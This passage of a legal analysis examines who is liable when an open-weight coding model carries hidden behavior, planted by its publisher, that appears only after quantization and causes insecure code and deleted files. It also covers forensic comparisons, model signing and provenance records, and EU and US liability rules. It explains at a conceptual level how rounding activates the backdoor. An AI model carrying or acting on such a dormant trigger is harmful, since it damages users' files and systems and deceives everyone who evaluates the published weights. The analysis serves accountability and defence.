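The clean model gave 8 insecure answers after compression, which is evidence that the company's tool doesn't sabotage every model it compresses. But the tool could still target one model by name, so the investigator also needs to compress the published model with an independent copy of the tool. If the compressed model still gives about 150 insecure answers, the company's tool isn't needed to explain them.

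In the example, the clean model is the publisher's declared starting point, so its good result also suggests that the original base was sound. But the publisher may have started from an altered copy, or from someone else's further-trained version that it did not mention. Such chains are common enough to take seriously, since models derived from others two or more times account for 7% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). If the publisher kept its intermediate versions, the investigator can compress each one to find the stage at which the behavior appears.

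A hijacked account is the hardest explanation to test from outside, because the host and the publisher hold the evidence. An archived copy with a different fingerprint supports the publisher's story, but a dishonest publisher could prepare one afterwards. Login records from the host, or a dated signature on the archived copy, are harder to fake.

### When another compression method shows nothing

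If the publisher's expert compresses the same published model with a different 4-bit tool and finds 9 insecure answers instead of 150, the expert may still be honest. The planted behavior depends on where each weight falls within its rounding interval, and another method uses different intervals.

In the one-weight example from the beginning, a step of 0.2 raised the weight from 0.32 to 0.4, above the 0.35 threshold for flawed code. With a step of 0.3, dividing the same weight by the step gives about 1.07, which rounds to 1, so the weight becomes 0.3. It stays below the threshold, and the model writes safe code. The planted errors in the translation models of Dardini and colleagues likewise became rare under some other compression methods.

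The expert's result is therefore compatible with the claimant's. A court should first ask whether anyone has repeated the exact compression that preceded the harm. Using a format with the same name may not repeat it. For some models in Liu and Tsai's trial, the mixture of number formats labelled "Q4_K_M" differed from the tool's standard mixture in 75 to 100 groups of weights.

### Records that must exist before the accident

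Much of this work is impossible without records. The most developed kind of record is a signature on the published model. The publisher computes a fingerprint of every file and cryptographically signs the list of fingerprints, so that anyone can later check who signed it and whether a file has changed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) as a way to verify that models are authentic and untampered.

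A valid signature proves that a model's weights are the ones the publisher released, not that they behave well. If the publisher planted harmful behavior in them, the signature removes the defense that someone swapped the file. Signing protects an honest publisher whose file someone else later altered. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, acknowledges that signing guarantees neither performance nor robustness, but it also describes producers who sign as "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is wrong for planted behavior.

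The same guide recommends signing the model at the end of training and again at publication. A difference between the two signatures would suggest that an insider changed the weights. The guide also warns that long-lived signing keys can leak, which would let a thief sign in the publisher's name. It describes short-lived certificates as the emerging alternative.

Without signatures, an impostor can upload under a maintainer's name, and a maintainer can deny a genuine upload. Signing was once almost unused, and its adoption has grown unevenly. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype at Google's Kaggle that signs models automatically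 during upload.

The second record is a bill of materials, which lists the base model, training data, licenses and other components. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39% named any dataset, and 0.2% had a meaningful description. Every list lacked information about training, which may be due as much to the limits of the software that generated the lists as to what publishers usually disclose. Either way, an investigator who suspects a tainted base model will often find no reliable list of what went into it.

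The record that matters most here is the link from each compressed copy to its source, and it is the least developed. A complete link would contain:

- the fingerprints of the published model and the compressed copy
- the tool's release, build settings and processor type
- the exact number format of each group of weights
- the fingerprint of any calibration statistics

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. None recorded the full build environment, and the GGUF format has no field for it. Nineteen stated the llama.cpp release in their descriptions. The source weights and any calibration statistics were obtainable for 148 of the 198, so better record-keeping could have made many of these files checkable. One compiler setting removed most of the differences between processors with almost no loss of quality, but as of September 2026 it was not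 the default in llama.cpp.

The Coalition for Secure AI says that whoever compresses a model should sign the result, and at the second of its three maturity levels, each signature refers to the previous one. But a re-uploader can sign a manipulated file just as easily. Liu and Tsai therefore want the re-uploader to sign the inputs as well, so that a third party can repeat the compression and publish whether the result matched. Sharif notes, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that the two common formats for component lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check. The draft proposes a signed chain from training data to output, but it is one person's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard.

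How long to keep the records depends on when people can bring claims. Under Article 16 of the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue, starting only once they know or should know of the damage, the defect and who is liable. If the behavior stays hidden, those three years can start long after the download.

### Disclosure and presumptions under the Directive

A private customer will not compress models and count insecure answers, and in a member state that has transposed the Directive, she may not have to. Her claim against the company concerns the assistant, and she can prove that the assistant was defective without finding out who planted the flaw. It is mainly the company that needs the full investigation, to recover its loss from the publisher.

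Under Article 9, she can obtain evidence from the company if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The script and the empty folder may well do that. The court then orders the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the evidence. Under the recitals, a defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying existing evidence. That would cover a readable extract from the logs, but probably not a new experiment with 200 prompts. The company can request evidence from her too, such as her copy of the script.

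The company's duty to disclose evidence covers only what it still has, so national law determines the consequences of a deleted log. The Directive also does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a claimant who sues only the company needs to use national procedure to obtain the host's login records.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but eases it through presumptions. The court presumes that the assistant was defective if the company fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A script that deletes the photographs it was supposed to sort is close to that example, but a subtle security flaw in working code is not.

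Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. Lost files are typical of a faulty file-sorting script. A further presumption applies if technical complexity makes her case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. She then has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of complexity, and under them the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system's characteristics make proof harder. The Directive sets no percentage for "likely", but a result like 150 against 8 should be enough on any reading.

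The company can rebut every presumption, for example by showing that she had edited the script before running it. Later claimants may have an easier time because, according to the recitals, a court should be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. There is a strong case for treating copies of a compressed model with the same fingerprint as one series, but this argument fails for a copy that someone made by another method.

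The business client gets none of these advantages because its claim falls outside the Directive, so the three-way comparison is more useful to it than to the private customer.

### The burden in American courts

An American plaintiff normally has to prove that defect, damage and causation are each more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. This is lower than the high degree of probability that many European courts require where no presumption applies. If a test traced 95% of failures to the weights, that result would easily meet the American standard, provided the test matched the conditions of the incident. But no general American statute provides presumptions like those in Article 10.

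The nearest equivalent is the malfunction doctrine, which many states accept in some form. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a court may infer a defect without proof of the specific fault if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from causes that arose after the sale. The second condition suits a claim over the finished assistant. In a claim against the publisher, however, the publisher could reply that a third party compressed the model later, and the plaintiff would need the comparison with the clean model to answer.

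American discovery is broader than disclosure under Article 9. Once a complaint states a plausible claim, each side in a federal case can demand any unprivileged information that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. Either side can also subpoena outsiders, so it can get the host's upload records even if nobody sues the host. If a party loses electronic evidence that it should have preserved for foreseeable litigation, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets the court remedy the harm to the other side's case. The court may tell a jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence after a court order, even without a finding of intent.

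Expert evidence is the larger obstacle. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the plaintiff must show the judge that the expert more likely than not relied on sufficient facts and applied reliable methods reliably. A comparison with fixed prompts, a stated margin of error and saved files that the other side can rerun has a good chance of being admitted. An expert who compressed the clean model with a different recipe could face the objection that defeated Patodiya's first diagnosis. Experts are also expensive, and a claim over one family's photographs would rarely justify the cost unless many customers sued together.

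## Deciding whether compression shifts responsibility to the person who did it

If the tests trace the deletion of the photographs to the published weights, the publisher can still argue that the software company turned its model into a different product. The law already has a rule for altered products such as cars and machine tools, under which whoever changes a product enough is responsible for the result. But legal regimes differ on how much change is enough and on what happens then. In some, the person who made the change takes over the original maker's duties, while in others the injured person can sue both.

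What the person does with the compressed copy also matters. A freight company might compress the coding model and use it only in its own offices. A re-uploader might put the 4-bit file on a host, where thousands of strangers download it. The software company in the example sells an assistant with the file inside. Their legal positions differ even if all three use the same tool and settings and get identical files.

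### The Directive's definition of a substantial modification

Under Article 8(2) of the Product Liability Directive, a person counts as the manufacturer of a product if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. The European Parliament and Council define "substantial modification" in Article 4(18). If EU or national product-safety rules set a threshold, that threshold applies. Otherwise a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

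- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee that change.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

A court will probably have to apply these two conditions to an ordinary coding model in January 2027. The AI Act defines the term only for high-risk systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act's definition has little effect before December 2027. The General Product Safety Regulation, which the recitals name as a source of criteria, sets a threshold for consumer products, but that threshold also depends on an unforeseen change and a greater risk.

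Compression doesn't change the model's purpose or type, so the first condition depends on performance. A claim over faulty code concerns the quality of the code, which compression changes drastically. A court that looked only at general ability would miss this, because general ability barely changed in the GGUF experiments.

The second condition, which concerns the level of risk, looks easier to meet. In the hypothetical test with 200 prompts, compression made insecure answers far more common, so anyone who runs the compressed copy faces a higher risk. The company could fairly reply that the hazard was in the weights from the start and that compression only activated it, but that explains the cause of the risk and doesn't change its level.

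On this literal reading, the same compression is a substantial modification if the model was manipulated but not otherwise, even though the engineer can't tell which kind of model they have. That is odd, but strict liability often applies regardless of what someone knew. A bicycle maker who unknowingly buys a cracked fork is liable for the bicycle, so the engineer's ignorance is not in itself a reason to read the definition differently.

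Recital 39 sets a looser test, under which a change to the intended functions, compliance with safety requirements or risk profile would be enough on its own. It doesn't mention the manufacturer's foresight. A recital cannot override an article, so a court should require both conditions.

### What the publisher foresaw

The first condition is not met if the publisher's initial risk assessment foresaw the change. Any publisher of a model with 8 billion weights can expect users to compress it, and an honest one might note in its assessment that 4-bit versions lose a little accuracy. A user whose compressed copy loses a little accuracy has therefore not substantially modified the model, so ordinary compression of a model without hidden behavior should stay outside Article 8(2).

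The dishonest publisher foresaw what compression would do but left it out of the assessment. Read literally, the law rewards this omission, because a change that the assessment does not mention counts as unforeseen, and the innocent person who compressed the model may become a manufacturer. A court could avoid this result by asking what a truthful assessment would have contained. That reading seems better, since otherwise a publisher could shift liability to users by hiding what it knew. No court has yet had to choose between the two readings.

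Some small publishers will have no written assessment. Read strictly, the wording makes every change to their models unforeseen, so users of the most careless publishers' models run the greatest legal risk. A company can protect itself a little by choosing a model whose documentation names the compression methods the publisher tested and keeping a dated copy of that documentation.

### Whether an open license is consent

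Article 8(2) applies only to modifications outside the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it "authorises or consents to" a third party's modification, even a substantial one. If the publisher consented to compression, the person who compressed the model does not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), and the publisher cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose later.

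To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a license must let anyone alter the model freely, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Read literally, such a license is the publisher's written permission to make any change, including compression.

There are two reasons to doubt that reading. First, under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of other components merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. The recital does not settle the matter, because it concerns added components and services, and a license goes further than a failure to prohibit. The second, more practical reason is that an open license deals with copyright. If it also established control, a publisher would have to answer for whatever any stranger did to its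 model, including planting something in it. This would fit badly with the Directive's aim of not hampering open-source innovation.

A court is more likely to find that the publisher consented to compression if the publisher gave instructions for loading the model at 4 bits, or linked to a re-uploader's compressed file from its own page. In a comparable example from the recitals, a television maker presents its product as including a video application that the buyer has to download from someone else, and the maker stays liable for defects in the application. A publisher who plants behavior that compression activates needs users to compress the model, so it has a motive to give such instructions, which would then count against it.

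### Own use and sale

The freight company does not supply the compressed copy to anyone, but Article 8(2) also covers a person who puts a modified product into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and the definition excludes products that were already on the market. However, recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as new, so the company could become the manufacturer of a tool that only its own staff use. This would matter if the tool wiped private pictures that an employee kept on a work laptop, but not if it wiped only the company's business files.

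Someone who compresses a model at home for private use is not engaged in commercial activity and cannot become a manufacturer. If she loses her own photographs, she could claim compensation. A court may reduce it under Article 13(2) if she was at fault, but following common compression instructions would hardly count as fault.

Whether compression counts as a substantial modification makes little difference to the customer's claim against the software company. The company is the manufacturer of the assistant either way, and under Article 8(1) it is also liable for a defective component it integrated. Under recital 15, this holds even if the model came from a non-commercial publisher whom the customer could not sue under the Directive.

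The question matters more to a business that sells the bare compressed file. If compression isn't a substantial modification, the business might be only a distributor, with much lighter liability. But it becomes a manufacturer if it presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on the file. It may also be the importer if it is the first to bring a foreign publisher's model onto the EU market, and an importer is liable like a manufacturer. A non-commercial model was never "placed on the market" in the Directive's sense, so strictly speaking nobody can substantially modify it. The seller of the compressed file would then probably be liable as the maker of the first marketed version.

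### The re-uploader

A hobbyist re-uploader will probably fall outside the Directive, even though their file may reach more people than anyone else's compressed copy. The Directive covers supply only in the course of a commercial activity. Under recital 14, putting free and open-source software on an open repository does not count unless it is part of such an activity. The number of downloads therefore does not change a volunteer's position.

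The Directive can still apply when the downloader pays nothing. It covers software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It also covers products given away for a business purpose, and its recitals mention sponsoring campaigns. A company that gives away compressed models to attract customers for its paid software would probably be covered. If its compression was a substantial modification, the company counts as a manufacturer.

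A re-uploader who is not liable as a manufacturer may still be liable as a distributor. An injured person who cannot identify a manufacturer, importer or similar business in the EU can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor who does neither within a month is liable. A re-uploader who knows the publisher only as a username on a host may be unable to give a useful answer, so it should find out who the publisher is before offering the file.

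National fault rules still apply to hobbyists. One argument for requiring re-uploaders to test is that they choose the compression method, and researchers have warned about GGUF files in particular since 2025. A re-uploader who runs one test of 200 prompts could also protect thousands of people who would otherwise each have to run it. But many re-uploaders are unpaid and did not choose the model for any particular use, and no volunteer can test for every use. If courts demanded too much, re-uploaders might stop, and deployers would compress the same models themselves, perhaps with no better testing.

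A reasonable standard might require volunteers only to record the source and settings, state clearly whether they tested the compressed copy, and remove it quickly after a credible report. A re-uploader that advertises its files as checked or ready for business should have to show what it checked. Whatever a court expects of the volunteer, the publisher's liability in a claim under the Directive is not reduced, because Article 13(1) rules out reducing a manufacturer's liability on account of a third party's contribution.

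### The unaffected part, and the consequences of a new product

A person who became a manufacturer by modifying a product can escape liability under Article 11(1)(g) by proving that the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. A workshop that rebuilds a car's engine could use this exemption if the factory brakes fail. Compression rarely leaves any part of a model unaffected. Some methods keep certain weights at 16 bits, but the planted behavior depends on the weights that the tool rounds. The company that compressed the model could object that the real defect is in the publisher's design, but the exemption depends on whether the modification affected the defective part, regardless of who is to blame.

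The adapter attack is a better candidate because compression doesn't change the manipulated adapter itself. But the hidden behavior appears only when the adapter is combined with the compressed base model, so a court could still decide that compression affected the adapter.

Even where compression is a substantial modification, it does not simply shift responsibility to the person who did it. Article 8(2) of the Directive makes that person an additional manufacturer, but it contains nothing that releases the publisher, who still needs its own defense to avoid liability.

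Whether compression counts as a substantial modification also affects time limits. A manufacturer's liability normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, but under Article 17 a new ten-year period begins when someone supplies a substantially modified version. The supply date can also determine which law applies. A model released in November 2026 falls under the 1985 directive, but a substantially modified copy that a company first supplies in January 2027 should fall under the new one. In such a case, the claimant would want the compression to count as substantial, and the company would argue that it doesn't.

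### The AI Act's one-third test

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission explicitly mentions quantization in discussing them. If the publisher compresses its own model, or someone does so on its behalf, the result is part of the same model's lifecycle. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models) change significantly. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

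The guidelines include a formula for estimating the training computation of a typical language model. It counts floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the model with 8 billion weights learned from 15 trillion tokens. Before compressing it, the engineer calibrates the tool on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in total. Calibration takes about 2 operations per weight per token, compared with about 6 for training, because it skips the calculations needed to learn from the text. The table also includes a publisher who plants behavior in someone else's model by training it further on 50 million tokens, a figure chosen for illustration.

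| Work on the model | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times as much |
| One-third threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ | – |
| Planting behavior by further training | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 100,000 times less |
| Calibration before compression | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 57 million times less |

A tool that rounds without calibration needs even fewer operations. The calibration figure may be too high, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. If the engineer cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training of such a model took, a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² operations replaces the relative one. Calibration is also below this threshold, since it takes about one eight-millionth of that number of operations.

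So none of the three, the freight company, the re-uploader or the software company, becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by compressing it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such a change of status as exceptional and the high threshold as a way to support innovation. But if a publisher has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and offers that system in the EU counts as the model's provider, whether or not it compressed anything.

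The test has no direct effect on the customer's claim, so the software company cannot defend itself under the Directive by showing that it stayed below a third. The European Commission states that the guidelines cover only the AI Act, not other EU laws such as those on liability. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The objection that behavior matters more than computation

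The obvious objection is that the test measures effort rather than how dangerously the model behaves. Compression takes almost no computation, yet in the 2024 experiments it turned a model that wrote mostly secure code into one that rarely did. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung observe more generally in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that people who modify a model can unintentionally increase its risks, for instance by weakening its safety features. Rules that apply only to the original developer may miss these risks.

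A change in behavior could count under the Commission's criterion, because computation is only an indicator of a significant change. The change here probably would not qualify. A model that writes insecure code but keeps its score on a knowledge test has much the same generality and capabilities as before, and a model of this size will rarely pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense.

The reply is that the test leaves responsibility with the author of the weights, who knows what is in them. This is convincing for compression. If the person who compressed the model counted as a provider, they would have no training content to summarize, and their duties would cover only the modification. They would have to document the tool and its settings, a record that most GGUF repositories lack. But the open-source exemption would release many re-uploaders from even this duty, so lowering the threshold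 would achieve little.

A test based on behavior would also be hard to apply, because the engineer would have to find the planted behavior to learn that compression had made the company a provider. Williams and colleagues note that people who modify models may lack the access or information to identify the risks, while original developers cannot predict every modification. They expect that rules for original developers will have to address later modifications, and would consider direct duties on modifiers where modifications can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also mention clarifying how tort law applies to modifiers. This would suit compression because a court can look at the actual harm afterwards.

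The reply is much weaker when the publisher started from someone else's model. In the table, a publisher who plants behavior with 50 million tokens of further training uses a hundred-thousandth of the threshold amount, and would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Under the indicative test, this publisher therefore does not become the provider of the modified model, and the only provider is the developer of the sound base model. The test assigns duties to whoever did most of the training, even if someone else caused the danger.

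### High-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on a change's effects, not on the computation used to make it. Suppose the freight company buys a system that ranks job applicants, and its IT department replaces the model inside with a 4-bit copy to save on hardware. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

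Compression does not alter the system's purpose, but it can affect compliance, because the requirements include accuracy and robustness. A loss of half a point on a general test might not matter, but it clearly would matter if the compressed model began to reject applicants from one region. If the change is substantial, the freight company becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b), and the modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

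In this case, responsibility does shift. Under Article 25(2), the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, though it must cooperate and supply the information the new provider needs. The duties that shift are owed to the authorities, and the freight company may be unable to fulfill them for a model it does not understand. Other rules govern an injured applicant's claim for compensation.

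If the original provider tests 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the model in its first assessment and includes them in the documentation, a customer who compresses the model exactly as planned makes no substantial modification, and responsibility does not shift to the customer. A customer who uses an untested method risks becoming responsible. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines who has to reassess the system later.

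Article 25 will usually not apply to the re-uploader of a bare model, because it concerns AI systems and not the models inside them. If the software company built an applicant-ranking system on the compressed model, it would be that system's provider because it developed the system, not because it compressed the model. Article 25(1)(c) also covers someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, with or without compression.

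There is still no settled limit on acceptable loss of accuracy. Schnurr suggests that guidance could list changes that do or do not count as substantial modifications and, where feasible, set performance thresholds. His examples of changes to the model include fine-tuning and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, but not quantization. He also proposes that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. A company that compresses a model, then adds an adapter and later switches to another 4-bit format would be a good candidate for such checks.

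The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned Commission guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the AI value chain. In June 2026, Schnurr described this work as still in progress. By then, the Commission had published draft guidelines on a related subject, the classification of high-risk systems. It accepted comments on them until 23 June, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Under that draft, a provider cannot exclude high-risk uses just by saying so in its terms of service if its overall presentation promotes them, as datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains. A court might take a similar view of a publisher that forbids compression in its license but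 explains how to do it on its own page.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act similarly defines a change made after a product reaches the market as substantial if it affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Under Article 22, someone who makes such a change and then supplies the product takes on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the affected part. This rule doesn't cover the freight company, which supplies nothing, or a re-uploader who isn't acting commercially.

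Schnurr reports that under draft Commission guidance, whether a software update meets this definition depends on whether it brings risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors include new ways to attack the product and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. Compression that activates insecure behavior could meet this test, particularly in an agent that passes on values chosen by an attacker. This is less clear for a model that is itself secure but writes insecure code for others. It is also unclear whether a file of weights without a program counts as a product under this Act.

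From December 2027 this definition may also matter for compensation, because the Product Liability Directive gives priority to thresholds in product-safety law. If it does, the software company could find it harder to argue that compression was not substantial because it was foreseeable, since the Act's wording does not expressly require that the manufacturer failed to foresee the change.

### Substantial change in American law

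American courts usually start from section 402A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which most states have adopted in some form. A seller is strictly liable only if the product is expected to reach the user, and does reach the user, "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". The publisher would argue that compression was a substantial change. But the plaintiff would first have to show that weights are a product and that the publisher was in the business of selling them, and neither is certain for a free model.

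In 1965 the Institute took no position on products that a buyer is expected to process further, but comment p gives two examples. A seller of raw coffee beans that contain arsenic cannot expect to escape all liability just because the buyer roasts them. A producer of pig iron is less likely to be strictly liable if the iron turns out to be unsuitable for a child's tricycle. Under the comment, the question is whether responsibility for discovering and preventing the defect has passed to the person who changes the product.

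Planted behavior is closer to the arsenic, except that a laboratory could find arsenic in the raw beans, while tests of the published model find nothing. A better comparison is a chemical that becomes poisonous only when roasted. The seller knows about the chemical and expects buyers to roast the beans, so it would be strange to say that the roaster had become responsible for finding the poison. The argument is weaker for an unusual compression method that the publisher had no reason to expect.

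The leading cases concern machines, and states disagree about whether a manufacturer is liable when someone else makes a foreseeable change to its product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, no matter how foreseeable the change was. In *Davis v. Berwind* (1997), an employer had removed a safety device from a meat blender. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court also ruled for the manufacturer, but only because the company could not reasonably have foreseen the removal.

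New York has since limited the effect of *Robinson*. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard to go to trial, because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built it for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn of the dangers of foreseeable alterations even if it is not liable for the design. A publisher who builds a model to misbehave after compression and tells nobody would have a weak defense under both decisions.

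In all four cases, the employer had removed or disabled a safety feature, and anyone who looked at the machine could see that something was missing. An engineer who compresses a model follows a normal procedure and does not knowingly remove a safeguard. This difference makes *Robinson* a weak precedent for the publisher, even in New York.

Section 402A does not apply to the freight company or the volunteer re-uploader because neither is in the business of selling the compressed copy, so a plaintiff would have to prove negligence. The software company is a commercial seller, so if the assistant counts as a product, the company can be strictly liable for a defect that came from its supplier. Whether compression was a substantial change matters mainly to the company's dispute with the publisher.

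Some states protect sellers who did not manufacture the product, and compressing a model can determine whether a seller keeps that protection. Under section 82.003 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, such a seller is generally not liable unless it altered the product and the alteration caused the harm. A Texas business that resells a publisher's model unchanged could rely on the statute, but if it sold a 4-bit copy it had made itself, the plaintiff would have a good argument that the statute did not protect it.

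## What the publisher owes

Compression rarely frees the publisher from responsibility, but how much the publisher owes depends on how the hidden behavior got into the weights. In the example, the publisher put it there on purpose. The customer could also have lost her photographs if the publisher had fine-tuned someone else's model without knowing it contained the behavior, or if an attacker had taken over the publisher's hosting account and uploaded manipulated weights under its name.

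| Basis of claim | Dishonest publisher | Deceived publisher | Hijacked publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional harm and computer crime | Liable | Not liable, for lack of intent | Not liable; the thief is |
| Negligence | Liable, but intent is the stronger claim | Depends on what it should have tested | Depends on how it protected the account and how fast it reacted |
| Product Liability Directive | Liable if the release was commercial | The same, however careful it was | Probably exempt, because it did not release the file |

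### Harm done on purpose

The dishonest publisher is liable even without product liability law, because people generally have to pay for harm they cause intentionally. Under section 826 of the German Civil Code, for example, anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals must compensate them. The rule covers purely financial losses, so the business client could claim its lost sales. The publisher can be liable without knowing who the victims would be, as long as it foresaw the kind of harm and accepted it.

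An American plaintiff could sue the publisher for fraud or for trespass to chattels, which means intentionally interfering with someone else's belongings. Some states apply this tort to computer systems. Fraud fits the software company's case because the company chose the model based on its description. The customer never saw that description, so trespass would be an easier claim for her.

### Computer crime

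The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Damage includes any impairment of data, so deleting photographs qualifies. Model weights are at least "information", and users who download a model have not authorized the loss of their files. Two related offenses in the section fit less well because they require unauthorized access to the computer, and the publisher never accesses users' computers.

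A first offense can bring up to ten years in prison if, for example, it damages ten or more protected computers within a year. Victims can also sue for compensation, generally within two years, but only in certain serious cases. The most likely ground here is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The customer might not reach that sum alone, but the statute refers to losses by "1 or more persons", so the victims' losses might be combined. Losses include revenue lost because service was interrupted, which would help the business client. But a computer outside the United States counts only if its use affects American commerce or communication, and the two victims in the example may have no such link.

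Proving intent is the main obstacle. In *Margolis v. Apple Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim by iPhone 7 owners whose phones had slowed down after a software update. The owners had to show that damaging the phones was Apple's "conscious desire", but their allegations supported only an inference that Apple knew the damage might happen. They argued that Apple wanted to sell new phones, but offered no facts to support this. The court had earlier let two California law claims proceed, for violating the state's computer crime statute and for trespass to chattels, so a plaintiff who cannot prove such a desire may still have a case.

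The evidence against the dishonest publisher is stronger than the evidence against Apple, because a large difference in behavior between a published model and its compressed copies normally takes deliberate training. But a publisher can intend the change in behavior without intending damage. A publisher who plants advertising wants sales. A researcher who uploads a manipulated model as a demonstration may know that strangers will run it and still hope that nobody is harmed. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer* also explains that the government must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

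*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires EU member states other than Denmark to punish similar conduct. Article 4, *Illegal system interference*, covers anyone who, intentionally and without right, seriously hinders or interrupts a system by transmitting, altering or deleting data. This offense fits the case of the ordering system that rejected orders for two days, and a separate offense, illegal data interference, fits the case of the photographs. States may leave minor cases unpunished.

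The recitals of the European Union directive describe botnets, networks of infected computers that an attacker can activate without their users' knowledge. Planted behavior also lies dormant, but the publisher leaves users to activate it. An engineer who compresses a model without knowing what is in it commits no offense, because the directive requires intent. The same requirement protects a publisher who was itself deceived. The directive gives victims no claim for damages, but national law may give them one. In Germany, a person who breaks a law meant to protect others must compensate those it protects.

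### Whether the user's act breaks the chain of causation

A wrongdoer usually remains liable when an innocent person does what the wrongdoer expected. A later act can end a wrongdoer's liability, typically when someone understands the danger and goes ahead anyway, and the publisher will argue that the engineer's decision to compress the model had this effect. In *R v Michael* (1840), an English murder case, a mother gave a nurse poison and told her it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where a young child found it and gave it to the baby. Neither the nurse nor the child knew it was poison, and the mother was guilty of murder.

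The engineer is in much the same position as the nurse. Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies the same idea to negligence. If the likelihood of a third person's act is what makes the defendant's conduct negligent, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability. A model with planted behavior is dangerous because someone will probably compress it, so the publisher should remain liable when someone does what it was counting on.

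The software company's failure to test the compressed copy does not normally break the chain of causation between the publisher's conduct and the harm, though it may make the company liable too. The publisher has a stronger argument that the chain is broken if the company discovered the behavior and sold the assistant anyway. A publisher that was itself deceived could also use this argument against a negligence claim if the user compressed the model by a homemade method that no publisher would expect.

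### Whether bare weights are software

A claim under the Product Liability Directive must involve a product, but it doesn't require intent. The directive's definition of a product includes software but doesn't say what software is. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books, and "the mere source code of software". A publisher could argue that weights should be excluded too, since they are a list of numbers that does nothing until an inference engine reads it.

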